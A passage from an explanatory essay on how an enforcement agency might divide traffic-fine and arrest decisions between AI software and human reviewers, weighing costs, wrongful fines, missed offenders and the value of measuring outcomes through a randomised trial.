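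The agency could save another 633 hours by letting the AI refuse the 7,600 false claims that reviewers would have rejected. But then the AI would be imposing penalties, and any driver with a valid excuse whom it refused by mistake would be fined without a person reading her explanation. The agency would do better to spend the first 190 hours it saves on the remaining claims, giving each one about six minutes instead of five.

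The waiver also gives drivers a reason to learn which phrases the software accepts. If they did, and half of the false claims got through, at least 4,750 offenders would escape. The agency could ask for proof from a random sample of drivers whose claims the AI had granted, and penalise those who lied. Reviewers might start refusing claims automatically, because they would know that the AI had granted none of the claims in front of them. The agency could help to prevent this by mixing in some claims that the AI would have granted, without marking them.

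### Choosing an arrangement

Whether AI should support or replace the decision-maker depends mostly on where the missing facts are. If they are in a database, as with a late parking payment, software should look them up and cancel the fine, and a person adds little. If they are in the picture, as with a wallet that looks like a phone, having a person confirm what the AI detected works well. If only the driver knows them, for example that she was upstairs delivering a washing machine, somebody has to ask her, because neither AI nor a human reviewer can learn this from the photograph.

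More severe penalties justify more human time. At a staff cost of €40 an hour, asking for explanations in the invented example costs about €23 for each wrongful fine it prevents. That is reasonable for an €80 parking fine and trivial compared with a driver losing her licence and her job. An arrest is worse still, because time in jail, such as Angela Lipps's five months, cannot be refunded. For facial recognition, software could safely cancel an alert when the warrant has expired, since this can only reduce the number of stops. The decision to stop or arrest someone should stay with an officer who can ask questions and listen to the answers.

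The agency also has to compare the two kinds of mistake. In the example, asking for explanations prevents 1,800 wrongful fines and lets 1,900 offenders escape. Leaving staff time aside, the exchange is worthwhile if a wrongful fine is slightly worse than a missed offender. For ordinary speeding, most people would probably say a wrongful fine is worse. Driving past a school at twice the limit is different, because letting a guilty driver off could lead to a death. An agency could reasonably let AI waive minor fines but require a person to approve any leniency in dangerous cases.

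An agency can make these comparisons only if it measures its results. The bail researchers could identify the good judges only because courts record what released defendants do. A parking authority that closes a case when the driver pays never learns whether the driver had an excuse. It could find out by running a three-month trial, randomly choosing which drivers to ask for an explanation before the fine and which to fine straight away with a right to appeal. Independent interviewers would then contact a few hundred drivers from each group, including those who never replied, and check their stories against any available records. The results would replace the invented 20% and 60% with real figures.
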